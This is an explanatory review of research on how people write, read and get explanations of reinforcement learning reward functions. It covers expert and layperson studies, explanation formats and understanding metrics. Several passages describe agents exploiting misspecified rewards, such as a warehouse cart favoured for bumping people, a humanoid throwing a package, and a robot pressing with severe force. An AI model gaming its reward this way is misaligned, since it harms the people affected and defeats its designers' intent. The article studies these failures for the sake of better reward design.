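# Interfaces that explain reward functions to the people who set an AI agent's objectives

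## What a reward function is and why its author can misread it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. A rule called the reward function gives a number to each step of the agent's behaviour, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour with a large total. An engineer may write the rule, or a person may teach it through examples and choices. Either way, it can reward something other than what its author intended. Researchers have therefore built displays that explain a reward function to the people responsible for it, and have tested whether the displays help.

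The designer is anyone who specifies the agent's objective, but that objective may be meant to reflect someone else's wishes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes reward design in practice as a collaboration between reinforcement learning practitioners and a domain expert, who knows the task but usually cannot write a reward function for it.

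### Rewards, returns and weights

At each time step the agent is in some state (a robot's position, say, or the arrangement of pieces on a board), takes an action and arrives in a new state. The reward function assigns that step a number. One run of behaviour, recorded as a sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory, written τ. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way:

G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

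The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards unless it equals 1. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a policy with the highest possible average return.

The discount factor is part of the objective, though it looks like a technicality. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calculates its effect for autonomous driving, where a time step often lasts a tenth of a second. With γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away counts for a tenth of its undiscounted value, one 46 seconds away counts for a hundredth, and one a minute away hardly counts.

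Many reward functions have a simple linear form:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The features φ(s) are measured properties of the state s, and the weights w set the trade-offs between them. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, argue that the linear form is easy to compute with and interpret, and that a designer can put any curves or thresholds into the features. The linear form also lets Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, describe a whole trajectory by its feature totals, so that its return is the weighted sum of those totals.

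An invented example shows what can go wrong. A cart carries parcels through a warehouse where people also work. Its designer picks two features, parcels delivered and bumps into people, gives them weights of +1 and −5, and applies no discounting. Each bump costs as much as five deliveries earn, which looks like a cautious rule. Three shifts are possible:

| Trajectory | Parcels | Bumps | Return | Designer's own ranking |
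|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 0 | 8 | Best |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | Middle |
| Hasty | 20 | 2 | 20 − 10 = 10 | Worst |

The designer would rather the cart stand idle than hit two people, yet the hasty shift earns the highest return, so a well-trained cart will be hasty. Both weights have the right sign and neither is absurd, but together they rank the shifts wrongly. Haste gains twelve extra parcels for two bumps, so the penalty has to exceed 6 before the careful shift scores higher than the hasty one, and 10 before the parked shift does. The formula doesn't show these thresholds because they depend on two facts about the warehouse, how fast the cart can go and how often speed leads to a bump. If a hasty cart could deliver 40 parcels with the same two bumps, the second threshold would rise to 20.

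The size of a weight also doesn't mean much on its own. As Shi and Knox point out, only the direction of the weight vector matters, so weights of +2 and −10 would rank the three shifts exactly as +1 and −5 do.

Even a reward function with a single feature can mislead. Knox imagines an agent that must reach a goal square on a grid and earns +1 for every move towards it and nothing otherwise. The agent can collect more by endlessly stepping back and approaching again than by reaching the goal, though the reward seems to encourage arrival. A reward of −1 for every step until the goal looks less helpful, but it works because the return is then the negative of the travel time. A fault like the cart's also appears in published reward functions for driving. By Knox's count, seven of nine give a higher return for crashing halfway through a drive than for staying parked.

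Sanneman and Shah (2021) write in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that people may understand every feature and weight in a reward function and still be unable to turn them into a plan. A practitioner in the 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues found it very hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

### Writing, demonstrating and comparing

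The most direct way to set an objective is to write the reward function as code, which language models can now do. Eureka, a system from 2023, has a language model propose several reward functions, trains an agent on each, keeps the best and has the model revise them using summary statistics. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) ran Eureka on a simulated humanoid instructed to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. The humanoid threw the package instead, but the statistics didn't show this because the package still reached the target. More careful instructions don't reliably solve the problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that when a language model was given an extremely detailed description of the objective, the reward function it wrote was often no better aligned than one written with no description.

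A designer who can perform the task, or guide a robot through it, can demonstrate it instead. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrations are close to optimal and looks for a reward function under which they would earn a high return. The result is a reward model, a reward function learned from human feedback. Demonstrations can leave parts of it uncertain. For example, if nobody stood near the robot during any of them, the algorithm cannot learn from them how much to reward keeping clear of people. In the experiment reported in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm names a feature that its learned reward leaves uncertain, such as a person or a laptop, and then requests further demonstrations.

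Comparisons ask less of the designer, who watches two trajectories and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into a reward model is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It puts the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B at

P(A ≻ B) = exp G(A) / [exp G(A) + exp G(B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(G(B) − G(A))]

The probability is one half when the returns are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training then adjusts the weights to make people's choices as probable as possible. Under the cart's faulty weights, the formula gives the designer only a 12 per cent chance of preferring the careful shift (return 8) to the hasty one (return 10). When the designer picks the careful shift, training lowers the weight on parcels and increases the penalty for bumps.

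The standard account assumes that people tend to prefer trajectories with higher total reward, as Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that the Bradley-Terry assumption can be limiting, though they use it in some of their experiments.

Shi and Knox treat each choice as an inequality, without using probabilities. Preferring the careful shift to the hasty one means that the bump penalty is more than six times the parcel weight; preferring the parked shift to the hasty one means that it is more than ten times the parcel weight. Each answer rules out the weights that contradict it, until only a small region remains. The method needs few questions, but one careless answer can rule out the right weights.

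An objective can also come from a conversation. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a language model guides users through a dialogue in which they criticise an agent's behaviour, and a second language model then scores behaviour using that dialogue as context. People who teach by talking, demonstrating or comparing never write a weight, so they have even less information than the cart's designer about what the finished rule rewards.

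### What an interface adds

Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI*, divide the work of an interface by stage of interaction. Specification alignment covers stating the objective and checking that the system has interpreted it correctly. Process alignment lets the user see and influence how the system does the task. Evaluation support helps the user verify and understand the output. Displays of reward functions belong mostly to specification, because they let a designer correct the rule before anyone relies on an agent trained with it. Watching the trained cart run into people would be evaluation, which comes later and takes more resources. The distinction is less clear when a display explains the rule by showing the behaviour it would produce.

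*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Danqing Shi, 2026) offers a reference model of how such an interface works. The interface samples data from the AI system, transforms the sample into a visual form and puts it on an interactive display. The person explores and compares the data, then responds with a choice, a ranking or a rating that goes back into the system. An early interface for comparing agents' behaviour sampled at random and showed pairs of short clips. The person pressed left or right to choose the better clip, up for a tie, or down for "can't tell". Shi criticises alignment research for treating the interface as an implementation detail. Three of the six interfaces in Shi's comparison have no entry under interactive display.

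Sampling deserves close attention because it can determine whether a designer sees a fault. If an interface showed the cart's designer only the careful shift and the parked one, it would report returns of 8 and 0, in the right order, and the designer would not see the fault however good the graphics were.

Some interfaces condense the comparison into an alignment summary, which reports how closely a reward function matches what a person wants. The summary can be a score, a plot or a short text. For the cart, it might show that the reward function orders only one of the three possible pairs of shifts the way the designer does. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient converts such counts into a number between −1 and 1.

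The literature has no settled name for such reports. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) use "reward alignment metric" for a grade of the reward function itself, and distinguish it from "alignment verification", which returns only a yes or a no. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) uses the same term for a measure of how closely a person's understanding matches a reward function that is assumed to be correct.

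### What the studies measure

A display can help in at least three senses. People may feel that they understand the reward function, pass a test of understanding it, or end up with a better one.

Researchers measure the feeling of understanding with ratings and votes. Sanneman and Shah cite earlier experiments that asked participants how helpful or easy to understand an explanation was. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) had participants vote for the display that most improved their understanding and separately checked whether participants had chosen the better of two reward functions, but did not test the understanding itself.

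For such a test, Sanneman and Shah propose four tasks. A person can describe in free text how the agent decides, pick the relevant features from a list and weight them, choose the best of several trajectories, or demonstrate the best behaviour. The first two probe feature understanding, which is knowing what the reward function values and in what order. The other two probe policy understanding, which is being able to tell or show what behaviour would result. Sanneman and colleagues use one score of each type:

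Feature ranking = (pairwise orderings of the weights that both the person's ranking and the true one contain) / (all orderings that either contains)

Best demonstration = 1 − [R(best) − R(person's)] / [R(best) − R(worst)]

In the second formula, R is the total reward of a trajectory under the true reward function. Both scores reach 1 for a perfect answer, but both can also be high when the reader has misunderstood the reward function. In the cart example, a reader who sees that bumps weigh more than parcels but does not notice that the rule favours running into people still gets full marks for feature ranking. Asked for the best shift under the rule, the same reader may well demonstrate the careful one, which would score 1 − (10 − 8)/(10 − 0) = 0.8 if the three shifts were the only options.

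Researchers can test whether people ended up with a better reward function by training agents on it and seeing how they perform. People can do well on this test without understanding the reward function. If the interface shows an agreement score beside each of two candidates, for example, anyone can pick the one with the higher score. Someone who fully understands a bad reward function may also do poorly because they don't know how to fix it.

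Many studies also measure workload, the mental effort that a task demands. The standard instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) describe the full procedure in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*. Respondents rate each scale from 0 to 100. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, they also pick the one that contributed more to their workload. These choices determine the weights used to average the ratings.

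Researchers often skip the pairings and report the plain average, known as the raw TLX, which can change the result. Among the seven people who completed the full version in a small online survey by Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, the plain average was about 52 and the weighted average about 65. Studies of reward functions also vary in how they use the questionnaire. Muslimani and colleagues used a modified version with a scale from 1 to 7 in a 2025 study and reported an unweighted average in a 2026 study. Scores are therefore safer to compare within a study than between studies. A low score is also ambiguous without a test of understanding, because a display can reduce workload either by making a hard judgement easier or by leaving out the information that made it hard.

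## How well experts and laypeople write and read reward functions without help

Researchers need to know how well people do without a display to tell whether one helps. Most of the evidence comes from two user studies that seem to disagree. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a simple task, and more than half got it wrong. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested people, most of whom had no training in AI, and concluded that they handle reward functions about as well as plain goals.

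### The Hungry-Thirsty grid world

Booth and colleagues used Hungry-Thirsty, a simulated world from 2009. An agent spends 200 time steps on a small square grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. At each step, the agent moves one square, eats, or drinks. Muslimani and colleagues later used the same world to test an aid for choosing between reward functions.

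Eating relieves hunger for one step and works only if the agent is at the food and not thirsty. Drinking at the water removes thirst, which has a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. A good agent therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and goes back to the water.

The designer sets four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table gives the reward function that exactly matches the stated aim, then those of participants P23 and P25.

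| | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Thirsty, not hungry | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| P25 | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1.0 |

Under P23's reward function, the agent can get the highest return by never eating, even though both participants' numbers look sensible (lowest when the agent is hungry and thirsty, highest when it is neither). By a rough calculation, an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns close to 0.5 a step. It could instead walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty again and walk back. If the food is three steps away, the agent has a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of arriving before it gets thirsty, and the round trip earns about 0.65 a step on average. If the food is nine steps away, the chance drops to 39 per cent (0.9⁹) and the average to about 0.4, so the agent does better by staying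 at the water.

### What the experts wrote

The 30 participants came from four US research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one a postdoctoral researcher. "Expert" meant that they had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. In a one-hour session, each person chose a reward function, a learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings, trained at least three agents and submitted the best combination. The researchers paid each participant $40, plus $10 if their agent came in the top ten. The first 12 people worked on a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 got a 4 × 4 grid.

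Participants received no explanation of the reward function, but the software plotted the agent's success at the task and its return under each participant's own rewards. It also showed a heat map of the squares the agent had visited and could replay a trained agent's behaviour.

Booth and colleagues then checked each submitted reward function with value iteration, a planning method that computes a near-optimal policy directly, so chance variation in training did not affect the result. A reward function passed if, in all 12 possible placements of food and water, its best policy kept the agent free of hunger for as many steps as the best policy for the stated aim did.

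Sixteen of the 30 reward functions (53 per cent) failed. Twenty-five of the 30 worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when the two were as far apart as possible. So at least 11 people wrote a reward function that worked in some layouts but not others. People did better on the smaller grid, where 10 of 18 succeeded, compared with 4 of 12 on the larger one.

A designer watching agents could easily miss such a fault. The software picked a new layout at random for each agent, and the hard case, with food and water in opposite corners, came up a third of the time. Someone who trained three agents had about a 30 per cent chance of never seeing it.

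Participants also thought aloud, and Booth and colleagues sorted their remarks into themes. They found that 83 per cent of participants set the rewards by judging how good each state was compared with the others. P25 reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger, and that being both is worst. This is a defensible ranking of individual states, but the agent maximises total reward. Under P25's numbers, the best policy is to drink indefinitely, which earns 0.3 a step, or about 60 over an episode.

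In Booth and colleagues' study, only 30 per cent of participants mentioned rewards accumulating. One of them, P23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to "accumulate positive rewards at the water", but P23's own reward function contained exactly that reward.

The participants also made the task harder than necessary. Every available algorithm could learn from the reward function in the first row of the table, which restates the instructions, but 97 per cent of participants added rewards or penalties meant to guide learning, a practice known as reward shaping. Some changed a number to fix a specific fault, and others guessed. P28, for example, said of one of the four numbers, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

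### Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward function may describe the task correctly but suit only the algorithm its designer used, a separate problem that value iteration cannot reveal. They call a reward function overfit if it performs better than another in one learning set-up but worse across a wider range of set-ups. They measure performance by success at the task, here the number of steps without hunger, and not by the return.

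This can happen because training is finite. For example, large rewards combined with a high learning rate may keep an agent from settling on the best policy in the time available, even though the scale of the rewards doesn't affect which policy is best.

The researchers first tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. They ranked the reward functions by how well agents did in training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. The rankings barely agreed, so a reward function's rank under one setting was a poor guide to its rank under another. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, was between 0.04 and 0.12. With one reward function, agents averaged about 94,000 hunger-free steps over a whole training run when the discount factor was 0.8, but about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

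The comparisons between discount factors are hard to interpret because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best. Changing the learning rate doesn't change which policy is best, but the comparison between two learning rates still gave a tau of only 0.11.

The ranking of reward functions also depended on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 107 reward functions that participants had tried and that worked in the easier layouts, using Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms (DDQN, A2C and PPO). For the six pairs of algorithms, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In the most extreme case, one reward function produced 232,055 hunger-free steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In a rerun with 30 agents for each algorithm, the gap narrowed to roughly 139,000 against 15,000. The plain reward function that restates the aim ranked first with both PPO and A2C.

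The experts often submitted a reward function that performed worse than another they had tried. One participant, P20, tried a function that gave about 138,000 hunger-free steps with DDQN, then submitted one that gave about 1,000. The researchers counted 15 of 22 participants (68 per cent) as having overfitted in this way. The count excludes people who tried only one reward function or whose final choice failed even in the easy layouts.

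That figure probably overstates overfitting. A participant counted as overfitting if any earlier attempt beat the final one by a set margin under any of the three neural-network algorithms, so people who tried more reward functions had more chances to be counted. The researchers also used their own settings instead of the participants'. When they averaged over the three algorithms, the share fell to 11 of 24, or 46 per cent.

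Practitioners outside the laboratory work in much the same way. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 of them, and 22 had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. Eighteen had judged it by watching the trained agent, and only two by scoring example trajectories, which directly checks which behavior the function rewards more highly.

Language models have since taken over much of this loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) covers 14 published methods that work broadly like Eureka. The rewards these methods produce often score far higher on benchmarks than those people write. Most are weighted sums, and later rounds mostly adjust the weights.

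High scores did not always mean acceptable behaviour. On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's reward, but the two researchers who rated them judged all nine unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well, so the benchmark's reward was at fault. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The raters watched video, where force is hard to see. Automation therefore saves the designer from coding the reward, but someone still has to notice when the objective is wrong.

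### Goals and reward matrices

Rani and colleagues asked whether reward functions are harder for laypeople than the obvious alternative, stating a goal. They built three small tasks. In one, a robot carries a suitcase around a workspace. In another, a robot stacks blocks. In the last, a self-driving car delivers a passenger and has to keep its battery charged. Each task has six or seven facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, including one that ends the task.

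To specify a goal, the user lists the facts that should be true at the end, and a planner finds the shortest sequence of actions that makes them all true. To specify a reward function, the user fills in a matrix of roughly 24 to 35 cells that pairs every fact with every action. When the agent acts, it receives the numbers for that action under all the facts true at the time. For example, a 50 in the cell for "holding the suitcase" and "exit the task" gives the robot 50 points if it leaves with the suitcase in hand. The interface labeled the entries "scores" and avoided technical terms.

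Rewards can express more than goals can. A planner that looks for the shortest route will never take a scenic one, whatever facts the user lists, but a reward function can allow it. Rani and colleagues also show how to turn a goal into a matrix by rewarding each goal fact that is true when the agent exits. Because the rewards for separate facts add up, the discount factor must be close enough to 1. Otherwise, an agent could get more reward by leaving early with half the facts true than by staying to achieve the rest.

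A correct specification can still be underspecified or overspecified. It is underspecified if the intended trajectory is optimal but others are too. The extreme case is a matrix of zeros, under which every trajectory is equally good. It is overspecified if the intended trajectory is the only optimal one but a shorter specification would achieve the same result. Length is the number of facts in a goal or non-zero cells in a matrix. Rani and colleagues consider underspecification more dangerous because the agent may do something unexpected, whereas overspecification may only rule out a clever solution.

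The scoring differed from these definitions in one way. The researchers checked each goal against a list of required facts, so a goal that omitted one counted as wrong. They judged each reward matrix by the behaviour it produced, so a matrix that allowed other trajectories as well as the right one counted as correct but underspecified.

### The four studies

In the main writing study, 15 people recruited online watched a video of an agent in each of the three tasks, then wrote both a goal and a reward matrix that would reproduce its behaviour. Two follow-ups changed the writing task, and a fourth study tested reading instead. The table gives the share of correct answers, the average rating of mental demand on a scale from 0 to 20, and the average time.

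| Study | People | Answers per form | Correct: goals / rewards | Mental demand: goals / rewards | Seconds: goals / rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study | 15 | 45 | 18% / 47% | 9.4 / 12.7 | 82 / 149 |
| Writing, clearer videos | 5 | 15 | 73% / 67% | 9.7 / 10.9 | 93 / 167 |
| Writing, scores for facts only | 15 | 15 | 67% / 67% | 6.6 / 9.1 | 84 / 120 |
| Choosing the right video | 15 | 45 | 93% / 91% | 6.3 / 7.0 | 83 / 91 |

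In the main study by Rani and colleagues, people got 21 of 45 reward matrices right but only 8 of 45 goals. The researchers had expected the opposite. Looser scoring of the matrices explains a little of the difference. If the four underspecified matrices are counted as wrong, people got 38 per cent of matrices right, still about twice the 18 per cent for goals.

Most of the wrong goals were wrong because people listed facts that were true at some point in the video but false at the end. For example, if the robot carries a suitcase across the room and puts it down, including "the robot is holding the suitcase" makes the goal impossible to achieve. Participants were describing the procedure instead of the required end result. In a reward matrix, points for an intermediate step do less harm and may even help.

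The published results are inconsistent about whether people's wrong goals added facts or left them out. The first results table labels every wrong answer a "subset", which would mean that people had left facts out. According to the text, however, 75 per cent of the wrong goals added incorrect facts and "0.027%" omitted some. Only the text fits the researchers' explanation. The "0.027%" looks like a proportion mislabelled as a percentage, since one wrong goal out of 37 is 0.027.

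The first follow-up tested the explanation with new videos that used animation to show when a fact stopped being true. The success rate rose from 18 to 73 per cent for goals, and it also rose for rewards, to 67 per cent. With five participants, the difference between the two forms is a single correct answer, 11 for goals and 10 for rewards. The large gap in the main study therefore reflects the videos more than the difference between goals and rewards.

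In the other follow-up, people saw only a version of the suitcase task and scored facts without pairing them with actions. The result was 67 per cent for both rewards and goals. Rani and colleagues infer that the actions had helped people write rewards in the main study, and that scoring facts alone is harder. The numbers don't really support this, because rewards did better without the actions than with them. Goals also improved, from 18 to 67 per cent, although the form for writing them had not changed. An easier task or a different group of people could explain both improvements.

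Overspecification, or saying more than necessary, was far more common than underspecification, again contrary to the researchers' expectations. In the main study, 6 of the 8 correct goals and 16 of the 21 correct reward matrices were overspecified. In the follow-ups, every correct answer was.

For the reading test, a separate group of 15 people saw a correct goal or a correct reward matrix and picked the matching video from three. They chose correctly 93 per cent of the time for goals and 91 per cent for rewards, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. This tested policy understanding, but it was an easy test because every matrix was correct, so a reader could pass by guessing the sensible intention behind it.

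### Effort and preference

People found reward matrices much harder to write than goals. In the main study they spent an average of 149 seconds on one, compared with 82 on a goal, and rated the mental demand, effort and frustration higher. The time difference persisted in both follow-ups. Reading times and ratings of mental demand were similar for the two, though people reported slightly more effort when reading rewards. The statistical tests treat each person's three answers as independent, which somewhat overstates the certainty of these differences.

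After the main writing study, 87 per cent of participants said goals were easier to specify and 73 per cent said they were more intuitive. Among the readers, 87 per cent also found goals easier, though they had read both forms almost equally well.

Participants also misjudged their own performance. In the main study, they rated themselves higher on goals (14.2 out of 20) than on rewards (10.2), although their rewards were right more than twice as often as their goals. The published description doesn't make clear which end of the scale means success, but it is almost certainly the high end, because the highest ratings come from the reading test, where nearly everyone succeeded. A designer's confidence in an objective is therefore poor evidence that the objective is right.

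### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the conflict comes from differences in emphasis. Rani and colleagues compare rewards with goals and find that rewards are no less accurate. But only 47 per cent of the matrices in their main study were correct, so the result doesn't show that laypeople are good at writing rewards. The experts' success rate in Hungry-Thirsty was also 47 per cent, but this is a coincidence, because the two tests differ in almost every respect.

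The expert and layperson studies differ most in their standard of correctness. A layperson's matrix had to reproduce one trajectory from one starting point, while an expert's reward function had to work in 12 layouts. If adjacent corners had been the only test, 83 per cent of the experts would have passed, a higher rate than laypeople achieved in any of the writing studies.

Chance and repetition matter nearly as much. Rani and colleagues chose tasks in which every action has only one possible outcome and the agent cannot get stuck in a loop, which removes the difficulty that misled the experts. In Hungry-Thirsty, the agent can collect a small reward for a pleasant state repeatedly over 200 steps, and the risk of thirst on the way makes a distant meal uncertain. The rules are simple, and Booth (2024) calls the setting trivial in *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, but working out the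 total reward that each policy would earn is much harder, even with only four numbers to set.

The laypeople also watched a demonstration of the exact behaviour they were supposed to produce, and could go through it step by step as they filled in the matrix. The experts knew the aim but had to work out what the best behaviour looked like and whether their numbers favoured it, while also choosing an algorithm and its settings. They were competing for a bonus based on the agent's performance. But they could train an agent, watch it and try again.

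Neither study can show how much expertise matters, because experts and laypeople were never given the same task. The groups were also less distinct than their labels suggest, since some of the experts were undergraduates and 5 of the 15 people in the main study of laypeople writing reward functions had taken an AI course.

The expert study is probably the better guide to real design work, because robots and vehicles operate for long periods under uncertainty and their designers seldom have a recording of the ideal behaviour for every situation. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and warn that they may not extend to larger or less predictable tasks. They suggest that a better interface might reduce the extra effort that rewards require. Booth and colleagues propose testing whether explanations, such as showing how much each component contributes to the reward, help experts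 write better reward functions.

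## Showing the weights, grouped features or heat maps

The simplest way to explain a reward function is to show all of it as a list of features and weights. But a long list is hard to read, and any shorter display has to drop something. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied this trade-off in a series of experiments, one with Mycal Tucker. They had in mind a robot that learns what a person wants by interacting with them, and they argued in 2021 that people would teach such a robot more efficiently if they could see the gaps in what it had learned.

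### Six formats for one reward function

Sanneman and Shah sort explanations into two groups of three types each. Feature-space explanations describe what the reward function rewards and penalises, and policy-space explanations show the behaviour that follows from it. Suppose the warehouse cart now has six features with these weights: parcel delivered on time +4, parcel delivered late +3, bump into a person −60, bump into a shelf −40, minute of driving −0.2 and minute of waiting −0.1.

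| Format | Group | What the designer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward information | Feature space | All six features and their weights |
| Feature subset | Feature space | Only some features, such as the two kinds of bump |
| Abstraction | Feature space | Three groups with average weights: deliveries +3.5, bumps −50, time −0.15 |
| Demonstration | Policy space | The best shift under these weights |
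| Policy summary | Policy space | The cart's behaviour in several situations, such as an empty aisle and a crowded one |
| Reward decomposition | Policy space | How much of the reward comes from deliveries, bumps and time |

The three feature-space formats would reveal different mistakes. A designer who cares about punctuality could see from the full list that a late parcel earns three quarters as much as an on-time one. The subset omits deliveries, and the abstraction merges the two kinds into one number. But the abstraction makes it easy to see the main trade-off, that one bump cancels about 14 deliveries. A reader of the full list would have to work out four such ratios, one for each pairing of a kind of bump with a kind of delivery.

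Badly chosen groups can also mislead. If a display grouped late parcels and shelf bumps as "minor faults", the group's average weight would be −18.5. Late delivery would then look like something the cart tries to avoid, when the cart gets a reward of 3 for it.

### The full list compared with grouped features

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of formats for explaining reward functions with different numbers of features. When there were more features, people understood less and reported higher workload. Direct reward information worked well for both simple and complex reward functions, but displays with all or nearly all of the information raised workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than every other format except direct information. When the reward function was complex,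 people also reported less workload with abstractions and rated them more highly.

The main argument for grouping features is therefore that it saves effort. A summary leaves out information, so a designer who is about to put a robot to work for months has good reason to study the full list. An operator who has to understand a robot while doing something else may not have time to do so.

Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), reports experiments that varied the reader's situation as well as the reward function. Some changed how many tasks people had to do at once when they received the explanation, and others changed how many agents shared the work. The results again suggested that complete information takes effort to process and that abstractions are a promising compromise, though the right feature groups depend on the domain, the context and the user. People also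 gave better ratings to scenarios with more agents. Sanneman interprets this to mean that many agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to understand than a few agents with complicated ones.

In the 2022 comparison, the researchers grouped the features by hand. That is practical for six features but not for hundreds, and it leaves open how coarse the groups should be.

### Grading what people understood

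Comparing formats requires a way to measure understanding. Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, tested four scores in an experiment with people. They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying factors behind scores that rise and fall together. According to Sanneman's summary, they found two factors. Feature alignment is how similar two sets of features and weights are, and policy alignment is how similar the resulting behaviours are. This result is the basis for treating feature understanding and policy understanding as separate.

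The policy scores were less strongly related to their factor than the feature scores were to theirs. Sanneman and colleagues think this is probably because people must also work out the best behaviour from the reward function, and can get that step wrong even after reading the weights correctly.

The scores can compare any two reward functions. A researcher could use them to check how close a robot's learned reward function is to what a person wants, or how close a person's interpretation of a display is to the reward function it shows. Studies of explanations make the second comparison.

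Feature ranking measures the overlap between the pairwise orderings in the person's answer and those in the true reward function. The cart's six features form 15 pairs. If a reader ranks the features correctly by the size of their weights, except for putting punctual deliveries above shelf bumps, the two sets share 14 orderings and contain 16 distinct orderings between them. The score is 14/16, or 0.88. Someone who gets half the pairs right, about what guessing would achieve, scores 0.33 rather than 0.5.

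Grouping limits the score because a reader who has seen only the three groups cannot order the two features within any of them. If ties count as no ordering, even a reader who understands the groups perfectly gets only 12 of the 15 orderings right, a score of 0.8.

The score also compares the magnitudes of the weights, so it can fail to distinguish a reward from a penalty. In a sample answer from Sanneman and colleagues, squares worth +1 and squares worth −1 tie as the most important. A person who believed that the cart is rewarded for hitting people could still get full marks.

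Best demonstration would catch that error, because it grades the behaviour the person picks. If the best route through a grid earns 5, the worst −3 and the person's route 3, the score is 1 − (5 − 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.75. Sanneman and Shah's 2021 version had no term for the worst route. Including it fixes the worst possible answer at 0 and keeps the score the same if someone multiplies every reward by ten. Guessing still usually scores above 0, because a random route usually earns something between the best and the worst.

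### How the information bottleneck groups a reward function

Sanneman and colleagues automated the grouping with the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what is useful for predicting something else. In their grid experiments, X is a square on the grid, Y is the reward for entering it, and Z is the region that the square belongs to on a simplified heat map. The method looks for the regions that

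maximise I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

Both terms are measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Informativeness, I(Y;Z), is how much the region reveals about the reward, and complexity, I(X;Z), is how much it reveals about the exact square. The number β sets how heavily complexity is penalized.

For example, suppose squares A and B are each worth +1, and squares C and D are each worth −1.

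| Regions on the map | Complexity | Informativeness | Value of the formula | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AB, CD | 1 | 1 | 1 − β | 0 |
| AC, BD | 1 | 0 | −β | 1 |
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 1 | 1 − 2β | 0 |

For any β between 0 and 1, the best map has the regions AB and CD. Separating all four squares would double the complexity without adding information about the reward. Once β exceeds 1, the penalty for a bit of complexity outweighs the gain from a bit of information about the reward, so the best map is a single region. A grid with many different rewards has many possible maps between these extremes. Raising β makes the map coarser by merging squares with similar rewards, and lowering it makes the map finer.

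If every square is equally likely and belongs to one region, complexity depends only on the number and sizes of the regions. Two equal regions have a complexity of one bit, four have two bits and eight have three. Similarly, "crimson" narrows down a colour more than "red" does, so a vocabulary that includes it is more complex. Earlier research had found that colour words in many languages come close to the best possible balance between informativeness and complexity. This was one reason to expect people to cope well with groups made by the same principle.

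Distortion, in the last column, measures how badly the map predicts the reward. The map gives each region its average reward, and distortion is the mean squared error of those averages:

D = (1/n) Σ (predicted reward − true reward)²

The AC region contains one square worth +1 and one worth −1, so the map would show 0 for both and be off by 1 on each. Sanneman and colleagues preferred distortion to informativeness because informativeness doesn't reflect how large an error is. It treats mixing up +1 and +0.9 the same as mixing up +1 and −1.

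### The grid and colour experiments

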